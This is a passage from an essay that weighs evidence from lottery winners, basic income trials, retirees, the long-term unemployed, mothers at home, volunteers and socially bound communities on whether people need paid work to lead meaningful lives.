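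People in the status group, who care about recognition, would have given up their jobs for the least money, although Jacobs had expected them to hold on to their jobs. They were also the most confident of finding another good job, and over half said they would look for paid work or start a business. For them, the guaranteed income seems to be a chance to find a better position. In the pay group, by contrast, 79 percent chose rest, hobbies or travel, and only 11 percent would have looked for another full-time job. Even in this group, 46 percent said they would volunteer or care for someone, which means many people who say they work for the money expect to keep doing unpaid work.

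Expecting a pay rise may also lead people to refuse a generous offer, but it is probably not the main reason. Workers under 30 have the most promotions ahead of them, yet they asked for the least money to quit. Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them also asked for less than others did. This doesn't necessarily mean they valued their jobs less, since someone who expects to lose a job anyway has good reason to take the money.

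### What people say and what they do

Three-quarters of workers in Jacobs's survey say they would leave their jobs for a full salary, but at least 85 percent of lottery winners stayed in work. The two groups face different choices. A winner who keeps her job has both the prize and the wage. Jacobs's respondents had to choose between two incomes, only one of which came with a job, so his question is the stricter test of what a job is worth apart from the pay. Many prizes are also too small to live on. And a worker who would leave his present job for a guaranteed income may be planning to take another, in which case he is more like the lottery winners who started a business than those who stopped working.

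Jacobs suspects that some people exaggerate their attachment to work, because they lose nothing by turning down imaginary money. If anything, evidence from lottery winners suggests the opposite. In a Gallup survey, 31 percent of American workers said they would stop working if they won $10 million, about twice the share of real winners in Ohio and Iowa who quit. The real prizes were mostly smaller, so the comparison is loose, but people may well find it easier to imagine quitting than to quit. In the camps, where the money and the work were both real, people mostly did what they had said they would.

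Basic income trials come closer to Jacobs's scenario, because people receive real money every month whether or not they work. In a German pilot with results published in 2025, about 120 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone received 1,200 euros a month for three years. They went on working about 40 hours a week, the same as a comparison group, and became more satisfied with their lives. In a larger American trial by the research organisation OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes got $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others got $50. Those who got the larger sum worked a little over an hour a week less and were about two percentage points less likely to have a job. The payments in both trials were too small to replace most people's wages, and recipients knew they would end after three years, when anyone who had quit would need a new job. The trials therefore provide little evidence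 of what people would do if they never needed a wage again.

All these people had also grown used to the idea of a job before anyone offered them money. This is true even in the Rohingya camps, which resemble a society without jobs in that only 11 percent of the participants had worked in the month before the experiment. Hardly anyone there could feel inferior to an employed neighbour, so Clark's British findings suggest that joblessness should hurt less, yet a few hours of work counting neighbours made people less depressed. But about three-quarters of the participants had worked in Myanmar, and the men still seem to have judged themselves as breadwinners two years after they had lost any legal way to be one. The experiment shows that people from a society organised around work can want to work badly enough to do it unpaid. It can't show whether their grandchildren would want the same if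 they grew up in a place where nobody had a job and nobody went hungry.

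## People who retire

Retirees are the largest group of people without paid work. Most of them chose to stop, most have a pension, and nobody expects them to look for a job. They still lose the timetable, the colleagues and anything else on Jahoda's list that their job supplied. If people could get those things only from a job, retirement would hurt about as much as a layoff, but on average it doesn't. Chan and colleagues report that Americans over 60 rate their life satisfaction at 7 or 8 out of 10, close to the national average of 7.7, although health and income tend to decline at that age.

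An average can hide people who do badly. To look for them, Wang (2007), in *Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process*, statistically grouped two samples of 994 and 1,066 American retirees by how their wellbeing changed over the years. Wellbeing hardly changed for about 70 percent, dipped and then recovered for about 25 percent, and improved steadily for about 5 percent, often after they left a stressful or unhappy job. Wang found no group whose wellbeing fell and stayed down.

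Some retirees may still be permanently unhappy. Wang's samples included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so they left out anyone who stopped work because of a serious illness and died soon afterwards. The method also fits a few typical curves to the data, so it could easily put a small number of permanently unhappy retirees into a larger group. Retirement also has at least one lasting drawback. Studies that compare countries with different retirement rules find that stopping early speeds up cognitive decline, which matters to anyone who hopes to spend retirement studying.

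### Purpose before and after retirement

Wang measured general wellbeing, not purpose. A 2002 analysis by Martin Pinquart, which pooled studies with 2,858 participants, linked retirement to a small drop in purpose. But retirement may not be the cause. People who are ill, newly widowed or tired of their jobs may lose their sense of purpose first and retire because of it.

*The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) used data on 8,113 Americans who answered the same questions every four years between 2006 and 2016. Participants rated seven statements on a six-point scale, including "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life", so this is one of the few studies that measured something close to felt meaning.

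The method relies on the rules for state pensions. Americans can draw 80 percent of their pension from the age of 62, and the full amount from an age between 65 and 67 that depends on their year of birth. People can't choose when they were born, and turning 62 shouldn't in itself change how purposeful they feel, but it does lead some people to retire. Reaching 62 raised the probability of being retired by 17 percentage points, and reaching the full pension age raised it by another 10. If purpose also jumps at those ages, beyond the gradual effects of ageing, retirement is the likely reason. The researchers used the size of the jump to estimate how much purpose changed for people who retired because they had reached a pension age.

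| Comparison | Difference in purpose linked to retirement (standard deviations) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Retired people against working people at one time | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| The same people before and after retiring | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.04 |
| People who retired because they reached a pension age | +0.32 | +0.07 to +0.57 |
| The same, in the first four years | +0.37 | +0.08 to +0.66 |
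| The same, after four to eight years | +0.20 | −0.15 to +0.55 |

Simple comparisons show a loss in sense of purpose after retirement, as Pinquart found. When the researchers adjusted for people retiring because they already felt aimless, the loss became a gain of about 0.3 points on the six-point scale. The range around that estimate is wide, and after the first four years the gain is too uncertain to rely on.

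The estimate also leaves out people whose retirement did not depend on the pension ages, such as a surgeon who loves operating and carries on until she is 75. The people who retired because they had turned 62 were 44 percent less likely than the whole sample to have been very satisfied with their jobs and 48 percent less likely to have had above-median earnings. They were also less likely to have degrees. The researchers conclude that the gain came from people leaving poor or unsatisfying jobs. This is plausible, but they inferred it from who retired at 62 and did not estimate the gain separately for people who had liked their work.

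Some of the people counted as retired still had part-time jobs. When the researchers looked only at those who went from full-time work to none, the estimate was still positive but could have been due to chance. Others will have taken up volunteering or looked after grandchildren, which is work in the broad sense. The study is therefore better evidence that people can do without a full-time job than that they can do without work. It still counts against the psychological claim about paid work, because if people by nature needed a job to feel a sense of purpose, leaving one should not have raised their scores. The one-source claim explains the gain better, since a dull job supplies little purpose and a retiree can soon find more elsewhere.

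### Chosen and forced retirement

Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees feel they had no choice about retiring, for example because they were ill, lost their job or had to care for a relative. In several countries, these people report worse mental and physical wellbeing than people who chose to retire, even when researchers compare people with similar incomes, health and former jobs. Mental health also falls less steeply among people who retire to spend time with their families or on their own interests than among those forced out by an employer or an illness. *The Impact of Retirement on Happiness and Loneliness in Poland* cites earlier research in which involuntary retirees were also lonelier.

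Forced retirees have a lot in common with the unemployed. For example, a machinist might lose his job at 58 and, after a year of applications, start to call himself retired. He still wants a job but can't get one, he has had no time to save for the extra years of retirement, and most of his friends are at work all day. Someone who retires on a date she chose five years earlier may be no busier than he is, but she has none of these problems.

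Part of the harm probably comes from whatever ended the job. A stroke or a husband's dementia would make anyone less happy, and researchers can't fully separate that effect from the loss of work with a few survey questions about health. The American study of purpose doesn't help separate them, because the researchers excluded anyone who reported being unemployed, disabled or out of the labour force at any interview, which must have removed many forced retirees.

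Chan and colleagues think choice is one of the main reasons retirees fare so much better than unemployed people. But some people gain from a retirement they did not choose.

### From unemployed to retired

Each year the German Socio-Economic Panel asks about 20,000 people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. In *Changing Identity* (2011), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb used it to follow 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years when they retired, and about 2,100 who retired from a job. Those with jobs rated their lives at 7.2 on average, both before and after retiring. The average for the unemployed rose from 6.1 to 6.5 within a year and stayed at about that level. In a column for VoxEU, the three economists compared this rise with the effect of marriage, which raises life satisfaction by about 0.2 points.

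Retiring from a job changes nearly everything about a person's day at once, so it's hard to say which change matters. Much less changes for a man of 61 who has been out of work for three years. On the day his pension starts, he presumably gets up at the same time and sees the same people as the day before. Household income rose by only 6 percent on average, and the gain in life satisfaction remained when the researchers allowed for changes in income and health. Four of Jahoda's five benefits are no more available to him than before, but he has moved from a group whose members are expected to have a job to one whose members are not. His life now meets the standard that he and others apply to it, without his having done anything. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the norm to work.

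Hetschko and colleagues drew on the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argued that part of people's wellbeing depends on living up to the norms of their group. The theory also explains why wellbeing does not rise when people retire from a job, since they met the norm before and still do. Among unemployed people who retired, men gained more than women. Women who had not been unemployed earlier in life gained almost nothing, which makes sense if people of that generation expected men to earn and more readily saw a woman without a job as a housewife.

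German law required many unemployed people to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. Hetschko and colleagues found that people gained even more from retiring when an outside event caused it, which suggests that lack of choice is not what makes retirement harmful. Being made to retire seems to hurt people who lose a job by it, while the long-term unemployed lose only the label of being unemployed. The researchers studied only people who said they did not intend to go back to work, so the finding may not apply to our machinist of 58, who still hopes for a job.

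Hetschko and colleagues went too far in concluding that failing to meet the norm was "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. A pension also ends the rejections and job centre appointments, and it provides an income for life, which would let people plan again, as Fryer's theory requires. The unemployed people who had still been looking for work did gain more than the rest, by about 0.4 points, though this estimate is uncertain.

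### Ten countries with different pension ages

*Why life gets better after age 50, for some* (Van de Kraats, Galama and Lindeboom, 2022) helps separate the effect of the norm of working from that of a secure pension. It compared men aged 50 to 70 in ten European countries on a twelve-point scale of depressive symptoms. At 50, men who were unemployed or disabled scored between 0.7 and 1.4 points worse than other men, depending on the country. The gap narrowed gradually as other men their age retired, and disappeared shortly after the normal pension age. Over the same years, more and more of the unemployed and disabled men described themselves as retired, including many who had no retirement income. A pension starts on a particular day, so it can't easily explain an improvement that begins years earlier. The researchers also found that neither less worry about income nor having more friends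 free during the day accounted for the pattern.

The Tinbergen Institute's *Why Life Gets Better after Age 50, for Some* (2025) reports that the share of unemployed men with depression fell by an average of 23 percentage points after they reached pension age, and did not start to fall before it. The final version of the study defined pension age as the earliest age at which each country let men of a given birth year draw a pension. The fall is about twice the difference in depression between widowed people and others. USC Dornsife gives it as 18 points in the first year and 37 points five years later. The researchers found no improvement among employed men, unemployed women or people on disability benefits. The result for people on disability benefits is particularly informative because they already have an accepted reason not to work, so reaching pension age does not relieve them of the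 pressure on able-bodied adults to work.

A pooled analysis of 29 studies also found that unemployment does more harm in countries with a stronger norm to work. In Switzerland, the gap in wellbeing between people with and without jobs was smaller in regions where fewer people had voted to cut unemployment benefits. Together with Clark's finding that joblessness hurts less where it is common, these results strongly support the conditional claim, at least for men.

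None of these researchers measured purpose, and, as with Clark's result, less distress need not mean more purpose. An unemployed man may rate his life higher at 62 because he is judging it by an easier standard, much as Lazarsfeld thought the villagers of Marienthal had come to want less. But this is less likely to be the whole explanation, because depression also fell, and symptoms such as poor sleep and loss of appetite have little to do with standards.

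### Whether retirees have earned their rest

Retirees may not show that people can do without work, because their lives may still draw meaning from the work they did. People often think of retirement as a reward for past work. A retired nurse may find her life meaningful because of the forty years she spent nursing, and feel entitled to her garden for the same reason. Even if she now finds meaning elsewhere, her case can't refute the conceptual claim that a meaningful life needs work, because her life has included forty years of it.

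Past work alone cannot explain why unemployed people feel better when they retire. A man who has been out of work since he was 57 and retires at 62 has done no more to earn his rest than he had at 61. Past work may still be necessary for this improvement, if people believe that forty years of it entitle a person to stop, but only from a certain age.

If that were right, people with patchy careers should gain less from retiring. In Hetschko and colleagues' study, many of the people who retired from unemployment had also been out of work for a year or more earlier in life. The men among them gained about 0.3 points, much the same as men with no earlier unemployment, and the women gained more than women who had not been unemployed earlier. People who retired from unemployment remained about 0.7 points less satisfied than people who retired from jobs. But in a smaller group whom the researchers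 could trace back to their last job, the gap already existed while they were working. When the researchers compared people's ratings with their own earlier ones, unemployment at the end of a career had no clear effect on satisfaction after retirement.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2019), in *Looking Back in Anger*, compared retirees who had lost their last job against their will with those who had wanted to leave it or had helped to bring that about. The first group was less satisfied after retirement, by more than their smaller pensions could explain. The second group showed no such loss. So the past does matter to retirees. But both groups had missed the last stretch of a working life, so if satisfaction depended on how much work retirees had to look back on, both should have been less satisfied. Lasting resentment over how the job ended is a better explanation.

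However, nearly everyone in these studies had worked for a long time. The early pension for unemployed Germans required at least fifteen years of insurance, so even people with interrupted careers had worked for years. For a better test, researchers could study people who reach pension age with very little paid work behind them, and ask about purpose as well as satisfaction. Countries that pay a pension to every resident, regardless of work history, would be good places to find them. If rest has to be earned, people's sense of purpose in old age should rise with the number of years they worked, and those who hardly worked should feel no better at 66 than at 60. If the norm of working matters instead, those who hardly worked should feel better as their friends retire.

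People who save hard and retire in their thirties would provide the opposite test. Chan and colleagues suggest studying them but did not do so. A woman who retires at 38 after fifteen years in a bank, for example, has supported herself and owes nobody anything, but everyone she knows is still at work. If she is content, that would suggest that feeling entitled to stop matters more than what other people expect. If she feels as unemployed people do until her friends begin to retire, the norm to work would be the most likely explanation, because she has the savings and the choice that unemployed people lack.

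## Parents, carers and volunteers, and the view that people need to be useful

Many people lose the sense of being useful when they retire. A mother at home with small children has no wage or employer, but she is clearly useful. Parents, carers and volunteers can therefore help show whether people miss the job itself or the contribution they made through it.

### Mothers at home

The psychologists Lucia Ciciolla, Alexandra Curlee and Suniya Luthar surveyed more than 2,000 mothers, most of them well educated, and asked whether each had a job and whether she wanted one. According to ASU Now's *To work or not to work* (2017), mothers who had a job and wanted it did much better on a range of measures than mothers who worked only for the money. Mothers who were at home and wanted to be there also did well. Those at home who wanted a job did worst, reporting the least fulfilment and the most emptiness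 and loneliness.

Fulfilment and emptiness are closer to felt meaning than the life satisfaction ratings in most studies of the unemployed. The mothers who were glad to be at home clearly did not need a job to do well. But the survey is equally hard to reconcile with the view that being useful is enough, because the unhappiest mothers were doing something very useful, looking after children all day. Part of what they lacked may have been company, since mothers at home who were happier with their friendships also reported more fulfilment.

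Ciciolla and her colleagues questioned each mother only once, so some may have wanted a different life because they were already unhappy. Other researchers followed American mothers of infants and toddlers and allowed for earlier depression. They still found that mothers without a job had more depressive symptoms only if they wanted a job. Mothers in good jobs also had fewer symptoms than mothers in bad ones, even if they would rather not have had a job.

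In *Doing what she thinks is best*, Holmes, Erickson and Hill (2012) used data on 1,141 American families and found that up to 71 percent of mothers of young children were not in the work situation they preferred. In Ciciolla's survey, mothers who stayed at home unwillingly most often did so because they could not find or afford childcare. Some of the contented mothers may have an adaptive preference. For example, a woman who gave up looking for a nursery place three years ago might now sincerely say that she would rather be at home.

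Mothers at home also have an accepted reason for not having a job, which unemployed men lack. In a German study that Chan and colleagues describe, unemployment sharply lowered life satisfaction for both sexes, but living with a partner made the drop larger for men and smaller for women. The survey in *Well-being balance and lived experiences* (2025) fits this pattern. Homemakers and retirees, counted as one group, reported somewhat higher wellbeing than people with jobs, and jobseekers reported the lowest. Fathers at home would be a better test of whether raising children can replace a job, because people are less willing to accept that as a reason for men not to have one.

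Some mothers who say they want a job may mainly want financial security. Women with their own income find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage. When couples divorce after 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45 percent on average and the man's by 21 percent. A guaranteed income would make these women more secure, but it would not replace the work for a mother who misses being an engineer.

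### Light and heavy caring

Chan and colleagues report that grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health than those who don't. Grandparents who are a child's main carers tend to be more stressed and to have lower wellbeing. In American and Chinese studies, the strain is greater for grandfathers than for grandmothers. A grandparent often takes over because the parents are ill, absent or in trouble, so some of the strain probably comes from the family crisis rather than the care.

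Even so, people who are needed more do not, on the whole, feel better for it. These studies did not measure whether their lives have more meaning, which is a separate question. A woman who washes and lifts her husband every day could be exhausted, even depressed, and still be sure that what she is doing matters, and Wolf would agree with her.

### An hour or two a week

Volunteering looks more like a job, because someone else usually sets the task and the time, and strangers benefit. Volunteers can also leave without losing income, which makes volunteering a good test of what a job provides besides pay. Chan and colleagues report that volunteering can improve life satisfaction, purpose and health among older people. The benefits appear at one hour a week, increase little beyond two hours, and are larger for people who feel appreciated.

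*A Prescription for Volunteering* summarises a study in which Eric Kim, Ashley Whillans and their colleagues followed Americans over 50. People who volunteered for at least 100 hours a year, about two a week, were less likely to die during the study than people who did not volunteer, and they had a stronger sense of purpose. They were no less likely to be obese, sleep badly or have chronic illnesses.

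In *Volunteering Predicts Mixed Outcomes on Subjective Wellbeing*, Keyes, Gradidge and colleagues (2026) used a survey that asked 7,146 adults of all ages in England how far "the things in your life are worthwhile", on a scale from 0 to 10. After allowing for age, sex, health and local deprivation, people who had volunteered in the past year scored 0.25 points higher than people who had not, and people with jobs scored 0.15 points higher than people without. Volunteers were no happier, no more satisfied with their lives and no less lonely than non-volunteers, and they had felt more anxious the day before the survey. People with jobs were more satisfied and less lonely than people without.

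In a survey that asked about something close to felt meaning, unpaid work was associated with it at least as strongly as paid work was, but the differences were tiny. Keyes and colleagues also had to count both someone who had helped at one school fair and someone who ran a youth club every week as volunteers, and their group without jobs included pensioners as well as the unemployed.

The larger problem is self-selection. People who already find life worthwhile are probably more willing to volunteer, and people in poor health are less able to. Randomised trials could deal with this, but Williams, Maghidman and colleagues (2026), in *Health benefits and harms of older adult volunteering*, found 182 papers on older volunteers that included only five such trials, all at high risk of bias. They grouped purpose with self-esteem and similar qualities, and three papers from the trials measured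 something in this group. One found a clear gain. The other two did not, although one of them reported earlier results from the same trial as the first. In another study, volunteers who felt overwhelmed scored lower on these qualities.

*Longitudinal associations between formal volunteering and well-being among retired older people*, by Jongenelis, Jackson and colleagues, describes a trial of 445 fully retired Australians. The researchers asked 201 of them to volunteer for at least an hour a week for six months, and only 73 did so. They then analysed the results for those 73. People who keep volunteering for six months are likely to be healthier and keener than people who give up, so this analysis reintroduces the bias that the trial was meant to remove. Chan and colleagues rely partly on this trial for their claim that one hour a week is enough.

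A different trial, which measured meaning in life directly, randomly assigned 384 people aged 50 to 96 to a programme that encouraged either volunteering or exercise, and followed them for six months. The researchers concluded that short-term volunteering did not reliably improve the psychological measures, contrary to what earlier surveys had suggested. The exercise may also have benefited the comparison group. Leung, Sing and colleagues (2019), in *Dual Impacts on Meaning in Life in Older Persons Volunteering*, followed 103 volunteers in a mental health programme for a year. The volunteers were searching for meaning less than before, but their sense of already having it had not changed. Volunteering probably does give some people a purpose, but much of the difference between volunteers and other people must exist before they start volunteering.

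### Four goods of work

Many philosophers who defend work value it for reasons other than the wage, so they would not be surprised that unpaid work can make life feel worthwhile. In a 2016 article, *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)*, the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four things work offers that money can't buy. Work lets people attain excellence, as when a joiner learns to cut a joint that needs no glue. It also lets them contribute to society, gives them a community of people trying to do something together, and earns them recognition. The list overlaps with Jahoda's, but hers is about what keeps people mentally healthy and doesn't include excellence.

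Gheaus and Herzog allow that people can find these goods outside a job. They give jobs a special place because people without independent wealth or an unconditional income must have one, and a full-time job leaves few chances to find excellence or community elsewhere. Someone who spends forty hours a week on dull and isolating tasks therefore misses much of what makes life good, and they regard that as an injustice.

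This is a strong argument for better jobs but a much weaker one for the claim that people will always need jobs, because it depends on their having no choice. If the bored worker had a secure income and forty more free hours a week, she could look for the same goods in a theatre group or a mountain rescue team.

A defender of jobs can reply that a good job supplies all four goods. A mother at home contributes a great deal and may become very skilled, but she can go all day without talking to another adult, and few people outside the family will notice how well she does her work. The English volunteers were no less lonely than other people, while people with jobs were less lonely. Unpaid work as it is now does have these gaps, though playgroups and decent public recognition could presumably fill some of them.

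Jobs don't reliably provide these goods either. In *What is Meaningful Work?*, Althorpe discusses museum guards who sat in empty rooms for weeks and office workers who drew diagrams that nobody would see. He argues that work is meaningful only if the worker finds it meaningful, it takes some skill, and it involves the worker in questions about what it contributes and to whom. One of those office workers may have a salary, colleagues and a pension, yet contribute more by teaching a neighbour to read one evening than by doing her job.

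### Needing one another

Jean-Philippe Deranty, a philosopher at Macquarie University in Sydney, is more worried about societies than about individuals. In the Farsight interview *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, he argues that people have always come together because they needed each other to survive. At work they have to cooperate with people of other races, religions and backgrounds, whether they like them or not. If nobody needed to work, he expects that something else would hold groups together, often hostility to outsiders.

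Some of the evidence on unemployment supports him. Chan and colleagues found that unemployed people in Europe don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, and some see more, but they tend to mix with others who are out of work. The anonymous letters in Marienthal also support his view, though political quarrels there cooled. But many workplaces bring together people of similar education and class. Schools, sports clubs and juries also mix people, and a society with more free time could have more of them.

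Noonan (2019), in *The problem with "post-work"*, argues that people are social animals who "need to be needed", and that labour has been the main way of meeting that need. He counts giving birth, caring for children and growing food as labour. He welcomes a basic income and less wage labour as steps towards freedom, but thinks that if nobody had to do one thing rather than another, people would lose the ability to care about anything. He values labour because other people's needs demand it. Rousse, in *A post-work world would be a solipsistic nightmare*, reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of Martin Heidegger. A carpenter's hammer is for making a shelf, and the shelf is for someone to use, so a carpenter at work is always dealing with other people, even when alone in the workshop.

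The mothers who felt empty at home are a problem for Noonan's view, because they were needed. He could answer that being needed is necessary for meaning but not sufficient, or that people must also be able to choose how they are needed, since he says hard work is no curse if people can choose it freely. Either answer is reasonable, but it makes being needed one requirement among others.

### Catholic teaching on work

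John Paul II made a religious case for work in his encyclical *Laborem exercens* (1981), a letter setting out church teaching. He defined work as any human activity, manual or intellectual, and taught that people share in God's act of creation through it. He held that what work does to the worker matters more than what it produces, writing that work is "for man" and man is not "for work". By working, he wrote, a person becomes in a sense "more a human being". He counted mothers' toil as work and wanted society to value it more. He proposed either a wage large enough to support a family or grants to mothers who stay at home. He also warned that machines, though they help workers, could harm them by replacing them and taking away their satisfaction and responsibility.

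Shortly after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended workers during the industrial revolution. He said that AI was posing new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which he signed on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence.

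People who don't believe in a creator have no reason to think they share in creation by working, but John Paul II's distinction between the product and the worker doesn't depend on that belief. A woman who learns to build a boat becomes more capable and patient, whether or not anybody needed another boat. She might say the same of learning the violin for her own pleasure. If an activity matters because of what it does to the person, it is not obvious that it has to be useful.

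### Whether care counts as work

Noonan and John Paul II both count care as work, as Tyssedal does. On that definition, contented mothers at home and people who find a purpose in volunteering fit the view that a meaningful life needs work. But the view then gives people no reason to want a job, apart from the money. It may not even require much work. If an hour or two of volunteering a week is enough for older people, a society could still provide that much after most jobs had gone.

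If work means paid work, the same mothers and volunteers are counterexamples to the psychological claim. They are numerous and fairly ordinary, as such counterexamples need to be, but imperfect, because most mothers at home depend on somebody else's wage and many have had a job or expect to have one again. Still, people who say that a life without work would be empty often switch between the two meanings of work. They defend work by pointing to nurses, parents, and farmers who feed the hungry, then conclude that everyone needs a job.

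Being paid can be better evidence of usefulness than volunteering. Strangers who pay for a baker's bread presumably want it, whereas a charity may invent tasks to keep its volunteers happy, and there are similar doubts about the charity boards on which wealthy women sit. But pay doesn't guarantee that work is useful, since somebody paid for the diagrams that nobody looked at. Most of the refugees in Bangladesh still wanted to do their counting when it was unpaid.

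Deranty defines work most broadly. He would count gardening, music or even chess as work if people are passionate about it and it meets a real need. Under this definition, almost any good life includes work.

### When a machine could do it better

If care counts as work, the argument that people need work in order to feel needed holds only as long as people need care from other people. Noonan asks whether we want "nurse-bots" to tend us when we are ill, and expects us to say no. Many patients might say yes if the machines made fewer mistakes than human nurses, who can also lose their temper. Deranty says that machines can't yet meet people's emotional and psychological needs, which leaves open whether people would still need human carers if machines could.

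People have long been replaceable, and a surgeon who saves a patient has done something worthwhile even if an equally good surgeon was free next door. But if the other surgeon is clearly better, the patient would be right to ask for her. Tyssedal's laboratory technician, who found meaning in helping to develop a vaccine, would be in the first surgeon's position if a machine could do her part faster, because insisting on doing it herself would delay the vaccine. She could still enjoy the work and get better at it, but she could no longer say that she was doing it for the patients.

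A father's evenings with his four-year-old daughter could still be meaningful if a machine cooked her a better supper, read to her with more expression and noticed sooner that she was getting ill. Plenty of people already cook better than he does, and she could listen to a recording by a professional actor, yet few parents conclude from this that they should stop reading to their children. She wants her father in particular to read to her, and a more skilled reader can't take his place.

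Illness is different, because if the machine is better at recognising pneumonia, a father who trusts his own judgement in order to feel needed is putting his daughter at risk for his own sake. He would do more for her by leaving the diagnosis to the machine and sitting with her during the treatment. The view that people need to be useful doesn't justify keeping a task he does worse when her health depends on it. He keeps the things that matter to her because he is the one doing them, though he might lose some of those too, since a child who grew up with a patient and affectionate machine might turn to it first.

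But good parents prepare their children to manage without them by teaching them to cook, to read for themselves and to know when to see a doctor. At thirty the daughter will need her father for almost nothing practical, but he may still count her among the main reasons his life has meaning. Their relationship will by then be much more like a friendship than like work in Noonan's sense.

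## Courtiers, wealthy wives and a Boston neighbourhood: lives built on social ties

Some people expect ties like the one between a father and his grown daughter to matter more as machines take over other things. The economist Alex Imas, now at Google DeepMind, thinks people will always have jobs in what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay for a human touch. Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, finds this kind of prediction plausible but worrying. She expects people would get their identity and standing from their connections, as most did before industrialisation. To see what that might be like, she looks at aristocrats at court, rich American wives, and an Italian neighbourhood in Boston where the men had jobs but didn't think much about them.

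### Rank at Versailles

The duc de Saint-Simon was a courtier of Louis XIV. Aristocrats like him owed their standing to family and rank. They did not work for pay, and when they needed more money they used their connections to get land or a lucrative post at court. Collier describes how Saint-Simon spent most of his life in disputes over matters such as which families could use a certain heraldic emblem, or whether magistrates could wear certain headgear in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there and whether their clothes hinted at an alliance. Catherine the Great was far more curious and open-minded than Saint-Simon, but her memoirs describe much the same life at the Russian court, where she had no privacy and almost every conversation was about getting closer to power. Even in the Paris salons, famous for their philosophers, people mostly exchanged political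 gossip, according to the historian Antoine Lilti, who studied what the hosts and their guests wrote.

Saint-Simon always had something to get up for. If meaning only requires caring deeply, his life had plenty of it. On Wolf's account he looks more like a Sisyphus who is content with his pointless task, because the things he cared about, such as who wore which hat, hardly matter.

Memoirs are a selective source, however. Collier admits that it would be unfair to judge a whole society by one disappointed man, but nearly everyone who writes a court memoir cared deeply about the court. A countess who preferred her garden and grandchildren would have written less. Royal favour could also make a family rich, which gave courtiers an obvious motive for their intrigues. This looks more like office politics than leisure, and people with a secure income would have less reason to behave that way. Hundreds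 of servants worked at the feasts, so Versailles shows how a small class lived on other people's labour. Machines could replace the servants, but the courtiers' rank also depended on having people below them.

Collier does not think people without work must end up like this. Following the sociologist Norbert Elias, she points out that the courtiers had grown up with centuries-old feudal institutions and ceremonies.

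### Charity boards in the Midwest

Ostrander (1984) interviewed wealthy women in one part of the United States for *Women of the Upper Class*, which Collier calls about the best modern study of people who live by their connections. Nearly all the women had no job and had never expected to have one, though their husbands worked, if only at managing the family's money. The women entertained, supported their husbands and made sure that their children married suitably. They spent most of their time on charity, sitting on the boards of the opera, the symphony and the hospitals and raising money from other rich people. They had learned fundraising in the Junior League, an exclusive women's service organisation.

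Most of the wives enjoyed this work, partly because it gave them responsibilities that no employer would have thought them qualified for. About a third disliked it and did it anyway. They could seldom point to anything their work had achieved, and one of them told Ostrander, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying."

The wives belonged to the same few clubs, and one woman from an equally grand family in another city still called herself an outsider twenty years after marrying into their circle. Many did not want the charities' professional staff or the people they served to have too much influence. Ostrander concluded that, for all their social power, most of the wives were subservient to their husbands. Collier thinks it was not a bad life, "just a small one".

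She follows Ostrander in seeing the charity work mainly as a way to mark the women off from people of lower class. But the remark about usefulness suggests that money, friends and an assured place in the city were not enough for them, and that they felt they had to justify their position by giving something back. Alexis de Tocqueville had noticed in the nineteenth century that a rich American would lose his reputation if he did nothing with his leisure. People expected Ostrander's women to do something, though not to have a job. The women's sense of obligation could reflect a mild form of the norm to work or a more basic need to be useful. We can't tell which from the interviews, because the women lived in a society where most people worked.

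Women slightly lower on the social scale also said they were content without careers. Betty Friedan argued in *The Feminine Mystique* (1963) that housewives' lives were unfulfilling. *How The Feminine Mystique Played in Peoria* (Jordan, 2015) drew on interviews with educated, married white women in Friedan's home town, many of whom rejected her argument. But they were defending their own lives against a famous critic, and some may have come to prefer life without a career because few careers were open to them when they were young.

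Exclusive groups can also open up. Mary Harriman, a nineteen-year-old debutante, started the first Junior League in New York in the 1900s, and its members volunteered among poor immigrants on the Lower East Side. Critics later complained that the league remained upper-class and, in practice, segregated. According to Women's eNews' *Junior League Remakes Itself for the 21st Century* (2000), it eventually changed. One branch was helping victims of domestic violence through the legal system, and another gave homeless people voicemail so they could look for housing and jobs. These results are much more definite than any Ostrander's women could point to. Collier could reply that the league changed because its members did. She suspects that since the 1980s people have expected even rich women to work for a living in some way.

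### Evenings in the West End

The sociologist Herbert Gans lived in the West End of Boston in 1957 and 1958, shortly before the city demolished it. Most of his neighbours were Italian Americans whose parents or grandparents had been peasants in Sicily and southern Italy. In Collier's account of his book *The Urban Villagers* (1962), the men had insecure unskilled or semi-skilled jobs and worked just enough to pay for the life they wanted. Brothers, sisters, cousins and a few childhood friends met in one another's apartments after work and talked until late. A man could win admiration by talking well but not by boasting about his job.

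In return he had to conform. People gossiped constantly and punished women for sleeping around, men for seeming effeminate and anyone for trying to rise in the world. Boys might bully another boy for doing too well at school. One family who had left for a lower-middle-class town told Gans, "People don't visit us here; they think we're rich." The West Enders distrusted anyone who set himself up as a leader, which is one reason they never managed to organise against the demolition.

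Gans liked his neighbours and wanted to save the neighbourhood, so he had good reason to play down their conformity. He emphasised it instead, which makes that part of his account more believable. But people who wanted an office job and a house in the suburbs had already left by the time he arrived, so the West Enders he met were probably more contented and more conformist than everyone who had grown up there, taken as a whole.

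The men of the West End had jobs, so their lives can't show what life is like without work, but they do show that a man can spend decades in paid work without looking to it for standing or purpose. This fits the one-source claim and makes it harder to believe that people by nature look to a job for meaning.

Gans thought that the mistrust of outsiders was mostly a rational response to poverty, exploitative bosses and hostile institutions, and that it was fading as people became better off. If he was right, a secure income might make close communities more open. However, the neighbourhood's young women were freer than their mothers to go where they liked and choose whom to marry, and Collier attributes some of this freedom to the chance to take a job.

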